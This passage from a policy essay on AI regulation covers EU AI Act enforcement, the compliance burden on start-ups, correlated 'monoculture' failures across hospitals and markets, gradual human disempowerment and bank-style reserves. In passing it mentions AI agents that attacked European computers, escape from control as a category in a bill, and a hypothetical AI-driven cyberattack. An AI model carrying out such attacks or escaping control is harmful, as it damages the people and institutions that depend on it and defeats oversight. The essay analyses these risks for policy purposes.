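The criticism is right that the Commission can verify little today, but the Act is still stronger than a voluntary promise. A company cannot drop these duties when a rival catches up, the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A developer that wrote a careless risk assessment could face penalties after an incident, even if nobody had checked the assessment beforehand. This gives companies a reason to be honest and thorough if they expect the Commission to act. The first formal proceedings will therefore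 matter to other developers as well as the two companies involved.

Benifei and his three colleagues also complain that the Union dropped its plans for liability rules, which would have made it easier for people to hold AI companies responsible for harm. A fine under the AI Act punishes the developer but does not compensate the hospital or small business that the model attacked.

### The burden on European developers

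Other critics think the rules are too strict. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. They feared that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European companies back. Meta gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

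The threshold makes this worry more serious. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, a training run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $7 million, and the price has been falling since. A European start-up can raise that much. It would then need a framework, outside evaluators, a model report and strong security, most of which OpenAI already has staff to handle, for a model that might be well behind the frontier.

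The Commission answers that most European companies will never have these duties. They build products on other companies' models, and its guidelines let the vast majority of developers do so "without excessive regulatory burden". A start-up just above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can raise the threshold for everyone. Making that argument requires time and lawyers' fees, so raising the threshold would help a small company more, as long as the Commission kept using its power to designate dangerous models below it.

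The Act also binds foreign competitors, so it does not put a European developer at a disadvantage within the Union. It could do so in other markets, where an American company with no European customers could avoid the cost of compliance. But the largest American developers want European customers, and California, New York and Illinois already require safety frameworks from developers above their thresholds.

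The November open letter argues that full enforcement would help European companies. It could make the models they buy more reliable and protect them from agents like those that attacked European computers this year. Mistral signed the Code in the same month as the letter asking for a delay, which suggests that the burden is bearable. This is limited evidence, though, because Mistral is only one company and is much larger than the start-ups with the most reason to worry.

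President Trump has accused the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would intensify that dispute. If the Commission avoided such proceedings to prevent a quarrel, European developers would still have to do the paperwork, but the rules would offer much less protection against the most capable models.

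## Slow and society-wide risks

American bills and the EU AI Act mostly impose duties on individual developers for their own models. Some harms depend less on any one model than on how many institutions use it, for what purposes and for how long. A hundred hospitals can fail on the same day because they share an AI supplier. A society can also hand over its decisions to AI one by one without anyone choosing that outcome.

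### Shared failure

Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI to manage their drug supplies, and that each has a 1% chance every year of an error serious enough to close it for a week. If the errors are independent, an average of one hospital closes each year, and its neighbours take the patients. Now suppose that all 100 rely on one model, and that the only danger is a single flaw with a 1% chance each year of closing them all for a week. The average is still one closure a year, but 99 years out of 100 have none, and in the other year all the hospitals close at once, leaving no neighbours to take the patients.

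Buying from several suppliers helps, but how much it helps depends on whether their models have the same weaknesses.

| Source of the errors | Expected closures a year | Chance that at least 25 close together | Chance that all 100 close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors at each hospital | 1 | Practically none | Practically none |
| One model for all | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Four unrelated models, 25 hospitals each | 1 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
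| Four models, half of each one's risk from a weakness they share | 1 | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Using four unrelated models makes a partial failure more common but nearly rules out a total failure. If the four share a weakness that accounts for half the risk, a total failure still happens about once in 200 years.

A global IT outage in July 2024, which involved ordinary software rather than AI, cost about $5.4 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. Canadian regulators use the outage as a case study of dependence on a few suppliers.

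Researchers call shared reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. A hospital that picks the most accurate model has done nothing wrong, and it has little reason to pick the second-best one for the sake of other hospitals.

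Monoculture can also do harm without a dramatic failure. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten firms, and each firm's software has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten firms use the same model and it gives the same result every time, the chance is 20%. The expected number of wrongful rejections is two in both cases, but with the shared model she is rejected by either none of the firms or all ten.

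Models from different developers often have similar designs, training data and training methods, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out, so they may fail on the same inputs. The effect is strongest among copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of such copies, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With *n* forecasters and an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent forecasters who would be equally useful is roughly

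*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which for ten copies is about 1.4. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly and a single copy 70.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine copies clearly added little.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared different models. They gave seven models 64 invented trading situations and set aside the part of each model's behaviour that was a direct response to a wrong price. What remained was still correlated, and the correlation was stronger between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. If the remaining behaviour of each model has variance *σ*² and average correlation *ρ*, the average of *N* models has variance

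(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. One model's variance was 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. With these figures, spreading decisions over eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

They then simulated a stock market. When AI traders had accurate information, their agreement brought prices closer to the true value as they replaced traders who acted at random. When every AI trader read the same false commentary, pricing errors in an all-AI market rose to five to seven times the baseline. This was a harsh test, because the commentary was unanimous and told the traders to act on it, and seven models are a small sample. The results are a good reason to check whether a second supplier brings independence, but they do not show how often real markets would go wrong.

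### A gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and consumers steer these systems on purpose, but the need for human work also constrains what the systems do. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

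This constraint weakens if AI does the work more cheaply. Wages and salaries have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, most households would need income from property or the state. A state that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers might resemble an oil state, which can afford to ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Harmful ideas have usually died out when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea even if it harmed people.

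People as a whole could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that keeps people in charge of purchasing may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a ministry may automate because a rival country has done so.

The usual remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford food and rent, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think the end point could be permanent loss of human control or even extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

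Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also expects damage to accumulate, but to end in collapse. Her "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a large total.

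Her scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated media have destroyed public trust, surveillance has spread, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. A society without these problems might have survived the attack, but in this one markets crash, earlier disinformation deepens social divisions, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

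### How well the arguments hold up

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both papers for treating technology as the main force in history. He says the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse and their societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people strike, protest and vote. November's elections, in which many candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, give his view some support. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and the public who might resist. Both can be true, and nobody has shown whether public resistance or corporate influence is stronger. Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause severe conflict before the technology arrives, and he does not claim that resistance would make the change peaceful.

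Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) argues that the paper makes no real case that AI systems would collude against people, and that lasting checks and balances are much more likely. The paper's claim requires only competition, so the first objection misses it. The second is stronger, since cheap copies of powerful models could keep control spread among many owners. But owners who rely on similar models would still be exposed to the same failures.

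The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more detailed objection. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. People as a group would remain rich, but most individuals might not. The post argues that power would then probably become extremely concentrated, unless the AI systems pursue aims their owners don't share. The few dozen people who run the leading companies and governments would have good AI advice and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control themselves. The post also argues that handing decisions to a trustworthy and more competent AI could be a good outcome.

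The danger that owners could gain power when they no longer need workers does seem better supported than the danger that the owners would all lose power too, because it is much easier to see how it would happen. However, a company or a state can pursue growth in ways that none of its leaders would freely choose, because a leader who holds back may lose the job. The distinction also matters little to most citizens, who would lose their influence in either case.

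### What a test of the model leaves out

Suppose 20 of the 100 hospitals in the earlier example use one model and the other 80 have separate systems, all with a 1% yearly risk of a failure that closes the hospitals using them. A new version of the model then halves the risk, and the 80 switch to it. Expected closures fall from 1 a year to 0.5, but the largest likely failure grows from about 20 hospitals to all 100. A government tester with 30 days or 300 would correctly report that the model had improved, but would not detect the new danger, which comes from the number of hospitals using the model and their lack of a fallback.

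Harm from long use raises a similar problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a check of single replies would find nothing wrong. Over months, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and make other views harder to consider. Li, Jiang and Liu stress that this is a scenario to investigate, not a finding about current products, and cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

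Testing still helps with part of the problem. If testers find the shared flaw before release, the developer can fix it for every hospital at once. Testers can also simulate many copies of a model in one market, as Ross and colleagues did. But they have to assume how many firms will use the model and what information those firms will share, which nobody knows before release.

### The single-incident requirement

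The FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident. If a model used to set drug doses caused one extra death a month at each of 100 hospitals, there would be 1,200 deaths a year, but only 12 at each hospital. A lawyer could argue that all the deaths are one incident because the same flaw caused them, but a court might well count each wrong dose separately.

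Even if the lawyer won, the definition would probably not apply, because an honest dosing error involves no weapon, crime, cyberattack or escape from control. The definition would probably also exclude an accidental shutdown of all 100 hospitals on one day for the same reason, even though that is a single incident by any ordinary meaning.

Gradual loss of influence fits the bill's definition even less well because, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains, it has no single agent or defining event. The cyberattack at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario could meet the definition, but a rule aimed at the attack would not address the years of damage that made it so destructive.

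A broader definition would make it easier for officials to abuse the power to suspend models. The EU's definition can cover slow and society-wide harms, but it does not settle who should measure them. A developer that assesses its own model can't see how many banks depend on a competitor's model with the same weakness.

### Slower training and limits on use

Rules on training could slow the arrival of more capable models and give people time to adjust. Suppose AI eliminates half of the one million jobs in an occupation, 30,000 workers retire each year, and employers stop hiring. If the jobs disappear over five years, retirements account for 150,000 of them and employers dismiss 350,000 people. If they disappear over 15 years, retirements account for 450,000 and employers dismiss 50,000 people.

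Slowing training would help less if employers had barely begun to use the models they already have. It also would not stop 100 hospitals from choosing the same existing model. Expensive training rules might even make shared failures more likely by driving out smaller developers and leaving customers with fewer models.

Rules on deployment can directly govern how AI is used, for example by limiting what it may decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. Oversight can easily become a formality. An official who must approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, for instance, has 72 seconds for each. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get round it, and countries without limits may become richer and stronger.

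A law could also require a hospital, for example, to keep a second AI supplier or be able to work without AI for a week. Switching to a second model is easier than working manually, but that model may share the first one's flaw. Manual work is less exposed to that risk, but staff would need regular practice to remember how to do it.

Officials would also have to monitor dependence on AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that watches for dangers to the financial system, proposed indicators of how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily customers could switch. It also said that dependence on suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets are particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce and AI systems lack transparency. Counting contracts would not be enough, because a bank might buy software from three companies without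 knowing that all three products run on the same model.

Loss of human influence is even harder to measure. Possible signs include the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the role of AI in writing laws. But relying on AI advice is not always harmful, and a patient who follows good medical advice from an AI loses nothing important. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real language model use, treats deference as disempowering only when it leads to outcomes such as a distorted view of reality or judgements that are not the person's own. A legal limit would be premature without a clear definition of gradual disempowerment, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even within military AI, researchers still need a formal framework that provides one.

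### The comparison with banks

Financial regulators have long dealt with institutions that look safe individually but can fail together. They use both periodic tests and permanent requirements. In a stress test, a bank calculates how it would fare in a hypothetical crisis. Capital requirements make the bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money, which absorbs losses.

The Bank of England's 2025 test found that the UK banking system could keep supporting growth even if conditions turned out materially worse than expected, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. Banks that pass must still meet capital requirements. In April 2026 the Bank kept one extra layer of capital, the countercyclical buffer, at 2%, according to RegAlert's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted British assets, that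 is £2 billion on top of its other requirements, and this capital helps even if the next crisis is nothing like the one in the test.

Reviewing a model before release resembles a bank stress test that doesn't require the bank to hold capital against losses. The closest equivalent to capital would be spare hospital beds, trained staff and systems that still work when the model fails. These would reduce the damage from a flaw that testers had missed.

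Britain also has a Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England, which must identify, monitor and act on systemic risks to the financial system, according to the Bank's *FPC Summary and Record* (2026). Kasirzadeh wants a similar arrangement for AI, with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced models.

The comparison with bank capital fails in several ways. Money can cover almost any financial loss, but spare capacity in one sector often can't be used in another. A hospital's spare beds can't help a power company, for example. Regulators have many past banking crises to learn from, and banks must report their positions, while no official has a full list of who depends on which model. A bank also holds capital against its own risks, whereas a flaw created by an AI developer harms thousands of customers, so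 a law would have to decide who pays for the reserve. Finally, capital protects against sudden losses, but no reserve can restore citizens' influence over a state that has stopped needing them.

Finance also seems furthest along in work on shared AI risk. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is running scenarios and simulations. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the Bank wants to know whether AI agents could worsen a crisis by all selling at once, and whether changing the goals firms give their agents would help. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate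 concern to global finance*.

Progress on regulation is still slow. A committee of British MPs criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under its rules for critical suppliers by the end of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

### The case for waiting, or for other laws

Opponents of new rules can fairly say that the evidence is thin. The best results on shared failure come from simulations, and the accounts of gradual disempowerment are arguments about the future. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow danger leaves people time to respond, and that they will understand it better once it begins and may have powerful AI to help them.

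Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as institutions learned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this as a serious reason for caution about predictions of disaster, but argues that past success does not show that institutions will adapt in time. Waiting is also riskier when a change is hard to reverse. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its pharmacists can't rehire them in a week. This is a good reason to collect data on dependence on AI now, since collecting it costs little and officials can stop if the data prove useless.

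Early rules could also target the wrong problem. A law requiring every hospital to buy a second AI system might add errors and cost while giving little protection if both systems had the same weakness. If the real danger turned out to be job losses, the money would have been better spent supporting workers.

Existing branches of law may suit some of these harms better than rules on frontier models. Competition authorities can block mergers and make it easier to switch suppliers, which would help limit concentrated power, but they can't guarantee that competing models will fail at different times. Labour law can require notice of layoffs and funding for retraining. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that the future of work is still an AI safety concern, because a decline in shared prosperity could increase polarisation and lead to worse crises.

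Liability law works best when a victim can identify who caused the harm. The hospitals could probably trace a shutdown to their supplier, but it is much harder to prove that years of advice from an assistant left someone isolated, since lonely people may also use assistants more. When many hospitals fail at once, the supplier may also be unable to pay. If each closure costs $50 million and one hospital closes a year, the supplier or its insurer can cover the claims out of income. If all 100 close together, the claims total $5 billion, and a supplier with $1 billion could pay only a fifth of them.
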